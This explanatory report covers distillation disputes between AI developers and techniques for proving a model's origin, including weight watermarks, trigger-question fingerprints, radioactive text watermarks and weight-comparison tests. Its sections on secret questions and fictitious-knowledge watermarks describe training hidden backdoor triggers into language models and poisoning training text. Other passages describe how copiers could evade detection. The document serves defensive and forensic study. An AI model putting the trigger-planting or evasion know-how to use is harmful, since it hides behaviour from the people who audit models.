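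It is unclear how much these defences achieve. The alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic had described its countermeasures, and was nearly twice as large as the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic detected it, but only after Alibaba had apparently collected millions of answers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects anti-distillation efforts to affect certain Chinese laboratories fairly soon. Chan thinks they will mainly affect the updates between major releases, which rely on fine-tuning, while the major releases depend more on computing power for pre-training.

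### Whether distillation is theft

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The developers' clearest complaint is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's contain a similar restriction. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks these terms, or sue, but suing is difficult if the customer is in China and bought access under a false name from a reseller.

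Copyright probably offers less help. US law protects works by human authors, so text generated by a model alone may have no protection. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights the company has in the output. Even where copyright applies, it protects the wording of an answer, not the skill a student model learns from it.

Trade secret law is unlikely to protect a model's ordinary answers, since any customer can request them. US law also allows people to discover secrets by reverse engineering, which means studying a product they obtained lawfully. It does not allow them to use misrepresentation, which could include using fraudulent accounts. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for protection because developers encrypt it, but a developer would still have to meet the law's other requirements.

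Critics also point out that developers trained their models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's complaint alongside its agreement to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright settlement. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, in one case over more than 20,000 songs, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. A distiller that accepted a provider's terms has broken an agreement, while a developer that copied a public web page may not have. But a developer that defends its own copying by saying that models only learn from text cannot easily call it theft when a competitor's model learns in the same way.

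China's accusation of double standards is weaker where it is based on American companies' use of Chinese models. Many of these models have open weights, which their developers invite others to use and which people can download without a fraudulent account.

Governments can act without settling the legal question. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that covert, industrial-scale distillation could lead to sanctions or to being put on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. Zhou found no company that had been added to the list for distillation by mid-October. According to Reuters, Chinese officials said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

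The case for sanctions depends partly on how much the distillers gained. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. Moonshot denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers thought the accusation lacked evidence.

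Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. That suggests Moonshot trained K3 on text that Claude wrote. But the web contains a lot of such text, so Moonshot could have collected it from there without deliberately distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which makes the White House's account more plausible.

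Even proof that Moonshot used Fable's answers would not show how much they helped. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and distillation does not replace the enormous computing power needed to pre-train a model of that size. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concludes that it is unknown how much of K3's advanced abilities came from distillation. The most direct way to measure this would be to repeat the later training without the American models' answers and compare the results, but only Moonshot has the data to do that.

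## Watermarks placed in a model

A watermark can help an owner show that a suspect model is a stolen or distilled copy, if the owner added the watermark to the original before anyone copied the model. It can be a pattern in the weights, a set of secret questions that the model answers in an unusual way, or a bias in the text the model writes. Many papers call the secret questions fingerprints, even though the owner adds them rather than finding them in the model.

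### A pattern in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, wrote a message into a model's weights while training it. The owner chooses the message, a string of ones and zeros, and a secret table of random numbers *X*. The table has one row for each bit of the message and one column for each weight that will carry the mark. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies each weight w_i by the number in its column of row *j* and adds up the products:

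s_j = Σ_i X_ji w_i

The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. Suppose three weights are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, and the row contains 1, −1 and −2. The sum is −0.5, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants the bit to be 1, training has to move the weights a little, for instance to 0.5, −0.4 and 0.4, which makes the sum 0.1.

The training program does this by adding a second penalty to the one for wrong predictions:

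total error = task error + λ × mark error

mark error = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)], where y_j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s_j))

Here b_j is the bit the owner wants to embed. The value y_j is close to 1 when the sum is large and positive, and close to 0 when it is large and negative, so the mark error shrinks as each sum moves to the correct side of zero. The number λ sets how much weight the mark error has in training. Uchida and colleagues used 0.01.

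The mark has little effect on accuracy because a neural network usually has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and training can find one that also holds the message. The team put 256 bits into one layer of an image classifier, spread over 576 values that were each an average of several weights. The marked network got 7.97 per cent of test images wrong, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) explains that all the bits can share the same weights because random rows of the table are nearly unrelated to each other. But the message must have fewer bits than there are values to carry it.

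Reading the mark is a white-box test, since the owner needs the suspect model's weights as well as the secret table. In these experiments, all 256 bits were still correct after ordinary fine-tuning, whether on the same kind of images or a different kind. They also survived when the smallest 65 per cent of the layer's weights were set to zero, a common way of compressing a network.

Adding the message to an already trained network worked less well. Changes strong enough to hold the message raised the error rate to 10.57 per cent.

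### A faster mark for a language model

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes a mark for language models that takes a tenth of a second to insert and needs no retraining. The mark is a 128-bit payload that records when and where a copy was in use, for example the data centre and server.

The program adds a tiny amount to some weights and subtracts it from others, in a secret pattern. The amount is 6σ/√*R*, where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and *R* is the number of weights that carry the mark. With a million weights, each changes by only 0.6 per cent of σ. To read one bit, the owner flips the weights' signs to match the pattern and adds them up. The changes then all have the same sign and total 6σ√*R*, while the original values mostly cancel out and leave about σ√*R*. Spreading the mark this thinly is probably why a large model can be marked after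 training, when Uchida's small network could not be.

Fine-tuning shifts the weights and can drown out such a small signal. The program therefore uses one batch of text to calculate the direction in which training would push the layer. It then adjusts the pattern so that a push in that direction does not affect the mark.

In the test, the researchers fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens. They report that fewer than 3 per cent of the stored bits came out wrong, and that an error-correcting code therefore recovered the whole payload. But an error rate below 3 per cent doesn't guarantee full recovery, because it allows up to 15 errors in the 511 stored bits, and the code is guaranteed to repair only seven, or 1.4 per cent. It has 64 check bits, and a code of this type and length needs about nine for each error.

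The recovery may well have worked as reported, because the true error rate may have been far below 3 per cent. But an owner can't rely on this code if the rate is close to 3 per cent. A stronger code would solve the problem. The payload needs only 128 of the 511 bits, so the owner could use the rest as check bits and correct at least 42 errors, or about 8 per cent of the bits.

The test was also limited. In the same paper, the researchers expect a thief to compress the model and then repair it with more training, for which they used between 50 million and a billion tokens. They marked only one layer, assuming other layers would behave similarly, and did not test the mark against anyone trying to remove it.

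### Tracing a leak to one copy

A mark that is the same in every copy can only show whose model it is. If each copy has its own mark, the owner can also tell which copy leaked. Uchida and colleagues suggested this for models that an owner distributes to several recipients. Mistral could have used such a mark to identify which customer's copy had appeared online as Miqu.

Adding a mark takes a tenth of a second, so a developer could put a new mark in the weights every time a server loads them. A 128-bit payload is ample for this. The first 32 bits could record the time, to the second, over a span of 136 years, and the other 96 could identify the server and the software that requested the weights.

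A server's mark shows which server a stolen copy came from, but not who took it. If 30 people could reach that server on the day in question, investigators would still have to go through its access logs. To trace a leak to a person, the developer would have to give each researcher or customer a separately marked copy. The stored originals also need marks, because a copy taken from storage would otherwise have none. Marking each layer separately would help if a thief had assembled a model from pieces taken from several servers.

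All of this requires the stolen weights to turn up, because the owner cannot read the mark from a model's answers.

### Secret questions with unusual answers

For a black-box test, the owner can train the model to give particular answers to questions that nobody else is likely to ask. Security researchers call this a backdoor, which is normally a form of attack. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, used it to mark image classifiers. They gave 100 abstract pictures random labels, such as "automobile", and added them to the training data. The marked classifiers gave the chosen label for all 100 pictures, and their accuracy on ordinary images stayed within half a percentage point of that of the unmarked classifiers.

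The watermarks lasted better when the researchers included the pictures from the start of training. When they added the pictures to a finished 100-category classifier, then replaced its output layer and retrained the whole network, it no longer gave most of the pictures their watermark labels.

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to language models. Its ten secret questions are jumbles of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and the answer to all of them is the Japanese word for hedgehog. Inserting them into a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one chip.

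How well these marks survived fine-tuning depended on the test. In the simplest black-box version, ten of the eleven fine-tuned models gave the secret answer to only 32 to 44 per cent of the questions. In a second version, every model kept all ten answers, but this is a white-box test because the owner has to attach a small private network to part of the suspect's weights. Wording the questions as a conversation improved the black-box version. In 11 of 12 trials, the fine-tuned model gave every secret answer, and in the other it gave 75 per cent. But some of these models had also become more likely to give the secret answer to questions that merely resembled the real ones. One did so for 36 per cent of such questions, which makes the secret easier to discover by guessing.

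Strange questions are also easy to filter out. Ordinary questions are harder to spot, but an odd answer to an ordinary question conflicts with what the model has learned, and training it on a few hundred such pairs noticeably damages it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues reduced the damage by choosing uncommon but sensible answers (*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, 2025). If a model asked about the best pet gives "dog" or "cat" 80 per cent of the time, the owner might pick "rabbit". The owner ranks the possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones that together make up the first 80 per cent, and picks one of the next three at random.

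With this method, the team put 24,576 pairs of secret questions and answers into a model with eight billion weights without much loss of ability. After fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, a model with 8,192 pairs still gave more than 60 per cent of the secret answers. An owner needs many pairs because each test reveals a question, which whoever runs the suspect model can then block.

A large supply of pairs also lets the owner give each copy its own set and trace a leaked copy by querying it through an API. Several recipients could try to defeat this by pooling their copies and refusing to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues therefore give each pair to a random selection of copies. If there are 2,048 pairs and each copy has a 24.3 per cent chance of getting each one, any three copies share about 29. Three conspirators would still give those 29 answers, because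 their copies agree on them. Each conspirator's copy contains all 29 pairs, while an innocent recipient's contains about seven. In tests with 2,048 copies, this method almost always identified at least one of three conspirators.

A company that runs a model also usually gives it standing instructions about style, and these can hide the secret answer. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, found that telling a model to talk like a pirate reduced the success of Nasery and colleagues' marks from 100 per cent to below 10 per cent. They trained their own marks under many different instructions. Nonsense questions then drew out the secret answer more than 99 per cent of the time, and natural questions about 83 per cent.

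### How often an unrelated model matches

Matches are good evidence only if unrelated models rarely produce them. Suppose an owner asks ten secret questions, and an unrelated model has a probability *p* of giving each secret answer. If the answers are independent, the probability of exactly *k* matches is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from ten. With *p* at 1 per cent, exactly five matches have a probability of 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5. Adding the much smaller probabilities of six to ten matches gives about 2.4 in 100 million.

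| Chance of each match | Two or more of ten | Three or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 8.4 million | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 234 | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 41 million |
| 10% | 1 in 4 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 610 |

For some marks, an unmarked model can have about a 1 per cent chance of giving each secret answer. Adi and colleagues' unmarked classifier with 100 categories gave one of the 100 secret labels by chance, and the one with ten categories gave seven, so the owner has to measure the rate for each kind of model. Russinovich and colleagues measured a rate of less than 0.1 per cent and require only two matches out of ten, for a false-positive rate of about 4.5 in 100,000. If the chance of each match were 1 per cent, the same rule would wrongly identify eight or nine of 2,000 unrelated models.

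Repeating the questions also raises the chance that an unrelated model will match. After some fine-tuning, Russinovich and colleagues needed up to 35 rounds of questions, and 270 in one case, for a 99 per cent chance of two different matches. If an unrelated model has a 0.1 per cent chance of matching on every attempt, 35 rounds give it about a 4.4 per cent chance of two matches. An owner should therefore fix the number of attempts before the test, or require more matches as attempts increase.

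The calculation also fails if the matches are not independent. When all ten questions have the same answer, as in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, an unrelated model that replies to gibberish with that word will match all ten. If one unrelated model in a hundred did this, the false-positive rate would be 1 per cent, however many questions the owner asked.

An owner can avoid this by picking each answer separately at random and keeping the choice secret. In Nasery and colleagues' scheme, a model that lacks the mark can do no better than guess which of three tokens the owner picked, so it will match at most a third of the answers on average, whatever its habits. That is far too many for a test with ten questions, but a longer test makes up for it. The team shows that the chance of more than *m* matches in *M* questions is at most

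exp(−(2/*M*) × (*m* − *M*/3)²)

The probability of getting more than 500 matches in 1,000 questions by chance is less than one in 10^24. A stolen copy that kept 60 per cent of its secret answers after fine-tuning would still pass this test easily.

### A secret kept outside the model

A list of questions becomes less useful each time the owner has to reveal part of it in court. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a small separate network, generated from a secret key, that turns any text into a coded string. The owner trains the model to turn such strings back into text. To test a suspect model, a judge picks a text, encodes it and sends the string to the model's API. If the reply is similar enough to the original text, the model carries the mark. An error-correcting code helps when someone has altered the reply.

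The key is kept outside the model, so a thief who has all the weights does not have it. Showing one string and its text in court also reveals little about the others. In tests on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, the mark always survived fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions. The older hedgehog method did equally well against ordinary fine-tuning in the same comparison, so *iSeal*'s main advantage is against people who see the test questions or tamper with the replies.

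The effect on the models' abilities varied, though the researchers call it minimal. On a set of language tests, the average score fell by one to three percentage points for three models and by nine, from 64 to 55 per cent, for Mistral 7B. The coded strings do not look like natural language, so a service that rejected such input would block the ownership test.

### Text that marks the model trained on it

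A distilled model has its own weights, so a watermark in the original model's weights doesn't carry over. Watermarks that rely on secret questions normally don't either, because the distiller never asks those questions. A watermark in the original model's answers can carry over, because the distilled model is trained on those answers.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to mark text as a model writes it. Before each token, the software calculates a random-looking selection of the vocabulary, called "green" tokens, and makes them more likely. In a common version, the calculation depends on a secret key and the previous two tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and each green token becomes about 20 times more likely relative to the rest. Someone with the key can recalculate the green lists and count the green tokens in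 a text without access to the model. In 100 tokens of unmarked text, about 25 will be green, and a count of 60 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the mark passes to a student. The researchers had one Llama model write 100,000 marked questions and answers, then fine-tuned an older, seven-billion-weight Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. The student learned traces of the bias. After a given pair of tokens, it became slightly more likely to choose a token that had been green in the training text.

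This trace is much weaker than the original mark, and it appears only after token pairs that were in the marked text used to train the student. The owner therefore has to prompt the student with material similar to that text and score a large number of tokens. When the researchers had access to the student's weights, they fed marked text through the model and scored 225,000 of its predictions. When they had only API access, they scored 600,000 tokens, which would take around 10,000 requests.

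The table gives the smallest share of marked training data that the tests detected with a false-positive rate below one in 100,000.

| Access to the student | Owner kept the answers the student trained on | Owner does not know which answers those were |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | 5% |
| Answers only | 1% | About 10% |

A provider is close to the easier case if it was already watermarking its output, has identified the distiller's accounts and has saved the answers it sent them. But the experiments used small student models and about 14 million tokens of fine-tuning data, and a large developer may use far more data from many sources.

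Counting repeated phrases, or marked text that the student copies from its prompts into its answers, can make the test wrongly flag a model that never trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues used only answers and left out their rules against counting such text, the test overwhelmingly flagged such models. With the rules, the models' scores were consistent with chance.

Further fine-tuning weakens the trace but doesn't necessarily erase it. In one test, a tenth of the student model's training data was marked, and the probability of getting such a high watermark score by chance was about one in 10^15. After a second round of training, on human-written text, that probability rose to one in 10^8. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) seems less encouraging, since its student models learned to write marked text but lost the ability when fine-tuned on normal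 text. The two results are compatible because a student may stop writing text that passes the ordinary watermark test and still have a faint bias that is detectable over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Even a clear trace shows only that the student trained on marked text, not how its developer got that text. If Moonshot's Kimi K3 turned out to carry a mark from Claude, Moonshot could still say it found the text online. A provider could weaken that defence by using a separate watermark key for accounts it suspects.

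A later approach uses invented facts instead of word choice. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) add passages about a fictitious person or thing to a body of text. The owner of the text can then ask a suspect model about that person or thing through an API. The passages read like normal text, so a developer is less likely to filter them out than a string of odd characters. Models memorized the invented facts better when the passages were longer, more frequent and more varied. The method is meant for owners of copyrighted text. An AI provider that used it against distillers would have to put false statements in its answers, and honest customers it wrongly suspected might believe them.

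## Fingerprints that reveal a model's origin

Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint needs no preparation, because ordinary training leaves traces in every model.

One trace comes from the random weights a model starts with. Before training, any of the thousands of units in a layer could develop any role, and small random differences determine which unit develops which. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but rarely changes their roles, so a fine-tuned copy still has similar units in the same places. A model with a different random start has them in different places, even if its developer used the same data.

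The order of the training data leaves a fainter trace. A finished model retains examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. Developers normally shuffle their examples, so two developers with identical data would almost certainly use different orders.

Models also have response patterns, such as frequently used phrases and typical mistakes. Anyone can observe these through an API, but they are weak evidence of copying because similar training data can produce similar patterns.

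### Comparing weights

The simplest way to compare two models is to list all the weights of each in order and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. This is the sum of the products of matching weights, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. It is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found scores above 0.99 between Meta's LLaMA-7B and ten models that other developers had built from it. Four unrelated models of the same size scored below 0.02. When the team trained a copy of LLaMA to move away from the original's direction, its performance on standard tests fell to the level of guessing.

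However, a thief can change the list of weights without changing the model's output. For example, a tiny network might have two units, A, which multiplies the input by 3, and B, which multiplies it by −1. The output is four times A's result plus B's result, so an input of 2 gives 4 × 6 − 2 = 22. If the thief swaps the two units along with their weights, the output is still 22. But the list of weights changes from (3, −1, 4, 1) to (−1, 3, 1, 4), and the cosine similarity of the two lists is only 0.07.

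HuRef accounts for such changes by comparing quantities that they don't affect. For example, a language model multiplies certain tables of weights together. A thief can scramble one table and unscramble the next, but the product stays the same, just as 3 × 4 and 6 × 2 both make 12. The ten LLaMA descendants scored at least 0.91 on these products, and the unrelated models scored at most 0.03. An owner who wants to keep the weights secret can publish a picture made from the products, with a cryptographic proof that it was calculated honestly. This could settle a dispute between two cooperative companies, but a thief has no reason to take part.

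Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the positions of the units as evidence. For each unit in one model, their program finds the most similar unit in the other, using each unit only once. If one model is a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 will usually match unit 1, unit 2 will match unit 2, and so on. If the models had separate random starts, the matches will be in random order. The program measures how well the order agrees with

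r = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (h × (h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its match's position. With four units and matches in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the distances are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so r is 0.8. A perfect match makes r equal to 1.

If the order were random, the chance of a perfect match would be one in 24 for four units and one in 3.6 million for ten. Real layers have thousands of units, and the program combines the evidence from all the layers.

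### What the p-value means

The result is a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the two models had independent random starts. It is not the probability that the models are unrelated. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models in 210 pairs, of which 141 were unrelated. If they had called every pair with a p-value below 0.05 related, they could have expected to be wrong about roughly seven of the unrelated pairs.

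In the actual results, all 69 related pairs had p-values below about one in 10^307, too small for the computer to store. These included pairs with Llemma, a maths model separated from Llama 2 by 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of Llama 2's own. Meta did most of that training to make Code Llama, which Llemma's developers then trained further. The test also showed that Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, shares an origin with Meta's Llama 2 70B. In a separate check, the team trained two models on the same data with different random starting weights and data orders. The p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.82, so similar training alone did not produce a false match.

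The p-value is valid as long as the owner's training treated all positions in a layer alike, as training usually does. The owner doesn't have to trust the suspect model's developer. But a thief can evade the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning.

A second test by Zhu and colleagues is designed to work even if a model's units have been shuffled. In most current language models, each unit in the layers it compares has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who moves the unit has to move both. The test matches the two models' units using the first set, then the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as p-values should be. It also recognised a Llama 2 descendant no matter which one of its 32 unit layers the researchers replaced with a newly trained one.

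Because this test works on single layers, it can show which parts of a model came from another. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had made the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test cannot determine whether one model was derived from the other or both were derived from a third.

Newer tools are faster. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) also matches up units before comparing weights, and classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs without an error, in under 30 seconds on a single graphics card. Finding no false positives in 90 unrelated pairs is encouraging, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might take up 15 gigabytes. It gives a probability with each verdict and can leave a case undecided. Such screening is useful because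 more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face list no parent.

### Comparing internal activity

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal activity of two models given the same 200 questions. For each model, it records the activity in one layer and makes a table of how similar that activity is for every pair of questions. It then subtracts the averages and calculates the cosine similarity of the two tables. Because the tables compare questions rather than units, reordering a layer's units doesn't change the result, and the two models' layers can have different sizes.

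Models derived from Llama 2 7B scored 0.997 on average in the layer the team used, and unrelated ones 0.22. The scores barely fell after long fine-tuning, whereas HuRef's did:

| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Further training (tokens) | HuRef score | REEF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.255 | 0.995 |
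| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.226 | 0.996 |

Such heavily retrained models can still be identified from their weights, as Zhu and colleagues did with Code Llama and Llemma. The HuRef scores measure how much the weights have changed, but the order of the units can stay the same even when the weights change a lot.

REEF gives a similarity score, not a p-value, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a model counts as derived from another. It is also less accurate when the candidate parents resemble each other. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reports a trial of REEF on 22 suspect models, in which the candidates included close relatives of the true parent. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21, so it identifies a model's family more reliably than its exact parent.

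### Tests that need only answers

These are all white-box tests. The best-founded black-box test relies on the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) names it after the palimpsest, a parchment that keeps traces of earlier writing under the new text.

The owner picks passages at random from the training data and looks up when each one appeared in training. The owner then scores each passage by the probability the suspect model assigns to it, which requires an API that returns these probabilities. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the owner subtracts the score that an unrelated model gives the same passage. Finally, the owner checks whether the adjusted scores tend to be higher for passages that came later in the owner's training. An unrelated model should show no such pattern,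 even if its developer trained on the same passages, because the owner shuffled the training data randomly.

The effect is tiny, with correlations typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 passages would give a p-value of about 0.16, which is not statistically significant. A million passages would give a p-value of about 10^-23.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers have published their training data. The test missed three Pythia models, with p-values of 0.03 or more, but fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text. Six models with no connection to the tested training orders all had p-values above 0.1. The test also revealed a mistake in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model. Its developers had apparently trained it on a different version of the dataset from the one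 they named.

The amount of data needed depends on what the owner can see:

| What the owner can see | Data used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, Pythia models | 100,000 passages of 64 tokens | p at most 10^−8 for 25 of 29 models |
| Probabilities, OLMo models | 1 to 5 million passages of 64 tokens | p below 10^−4 for all 12 models |
| Generated text only, from an API | One generated token for each of 3 million passages | p of 1.6 in 10,000 |
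| Text found in public, compared with phrases in the training data | 6.4 million tokens | Median p of 0.002 |
| Text found in public, scored by retrained copies of the owner's model | 640 tokens | Median p of 0.0014 |

The last three rows are for unmodified models, so a fine-tuned copy would probably need more data. In May 2025, the researchers estimated that a test with 64 million tokens would cost about $179 at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The millions of requests are a bigger obstacle than the money, because whoever runs the suspect model may notice and block them.

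The method in the last row needs very little text, but the owner has to repeat the last part of training several times, with the data in a new order each time. The real model should assign a higher probability to its own text than the retrained copies do. For a model that cost $200 million to train, repeating 1 per cent of the training would cost roughly $2 million per copy. The results were also erratic, with a p-value above 0.06 in a quarter of the trials with 640 tokens. In tests on much smaller models, the method stopped working once the suspect's fine-tuning data reached about 1 per cent of the original training data.

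The owner can choose the false-positive rate in advance. If the test requires a p-value below one in a million, an unrelated model has a one in a million chance of being flagged. But to convince anyone else, the owner has to disclose some training data and its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

Other black-box tests look for similar response patterns, which takes less data but gives no such guarantee. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the single tokens they choose. Its method assigned 59.5 per cent of 163 models to the right family, compared with 18.4 per cent expected from guessing. Although about two in five assignments were wrong, the method may help an owner decide which models to examine more closely.

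Kuditipudi and colleagues found a case where such a test fails. They compared a Pythia model with a fine-tuned copy of it and with a model trained separately on nearly the same data. An earlier method gave a similarity of 0.77 for the copy's answers and 0.80 for the separate model's. That method would have put the odds of such a result for an unrelated model at about one in 100,000, so the owner would have accused an innocent developer.

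### Three findings that are easy to confuse

| Finding | Evidence in the weights | Evidence in the answers | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models share weights | Units match, layer by layer | The suspect does better on the owner's later training data | Both developers started from the same open-weight model |
| One model trained on the other's outputs | None, if the student had its own random start | Similar style, reasoning or mistakes | The developer collected the text from the web |
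| The models had similar training data | None | Similar answers in general | Both developers used the same public collections |

Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it was trained from its own random initialization, and *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) classes such models as non-descendants in its benchmark. These choices suit an owner who suspects that someone has taken the weights, but they mean that a negative result is no evidence against distillation.

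REEF's results are less clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues tested FuseLLM, a Llama 2 model trained to imitate the combined predictions of three models. REEF gave FuseLLM a similarity of 0.9996 to Llama 2, whose weights it contains, and of 0.67 and 0.62 to the other two. So a middling score may come from distillation. The team reported three higher scores, from 0.93 to 1.00, for a related model, FuseChat. But these match, to four decimal places, the scores of three compressed Llama models in the same table, which looks like a copying mistake.

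A model can also be built from one model's weights and trained on another's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its own model R1, so the resulting models have Qwen or Llama weights but respond in some ways like R1. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidates by their similarity to each of five such models. The true base model was always in the top two but came first only once. In one case, the top candidate was another model trained on R1's answers but built from a different Qwen model. Their shared training source had made the two look more closely related than they were.

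### Llama 3-V and MiniCPM

In May 2024, three student developers in the United States released Llama 3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said it had cost less than $500 to train and performed nearly as well as much larger models. Users soon noticed that its code and structure were almost identical to those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

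The most persuasive evidence came from the MiniCPM team. They had trained their model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using unpublished images they had scanned and labelled themselves. Llama 3-V could also read the characters and made many of the same mistakes. Similar public training data could not explain this. Distillation could have, in principle, but Llama 3-V's weights also looked like MiniCPM's with a little random noise added.

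In June, two of the three developers apologised and withdrew the model. Their admission settled whether they had copied MiniCPM, which a simple comparison of weights might have got wrong. Both models openly contained Meta's Llama 3, so most of their weights would have matched even if Llama 3-V's developers had never used MiniCPM. A fair test would have had to compare the parts that the MiniCPM team had added or changed.

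### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was never settled as clearly. On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model, copying parts of its layers to form the experts and then training further.

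For each layer, their method calculates the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of each of four tables of weights. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so this produces four lists of 48 numbers. The researchers rescaled each list and calculated its correlation with the corresponding list from Pangu. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

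Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. The accuser's identity was unclear. The paper lists six authors, but zhangxinyue (2025) described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

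Critics objected that the method also gives high scores to models with no known connection. The objection is credible because a standard deviation measures how widely the weights in a table vary, regardless of where each weight is, so two tables with entirely different weights can have the same one. Neighbouring layers also tend to resemble each other, and two models may show a similar trend from the first layer to the last because their developers used similar designs and training settings. A correlation over 48 such layers is therefore much weaker evidence than one over 48 independent measurements.

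Yoon and colleagues showed that the pattern survives in known descendants, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own models. This suggests that the method would miss few real copies, but twelve models are too few to estimate how many uncopied models it would wrongly flag. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's score. The researchers also found similar patterns in another part of Pangu's and Qwen's layers, which adds some support but has the same weakness.

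Huawei's published code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The company said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Developers often reuse such code and are supposed to keep its copyright notices, so the line shows that Huawei used Qwen's code but doesn't show that it used Qwen's weights.

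The paper also accused Huawei's developers of probably knowing about the misconduct, but comparing weights cannot establish what they knew. Even if Pangu was derived from Qwen, this would not be theft in the usual sense. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets others build on it if they keep its notices, so the misconduct would be hiding where Pangu came from.

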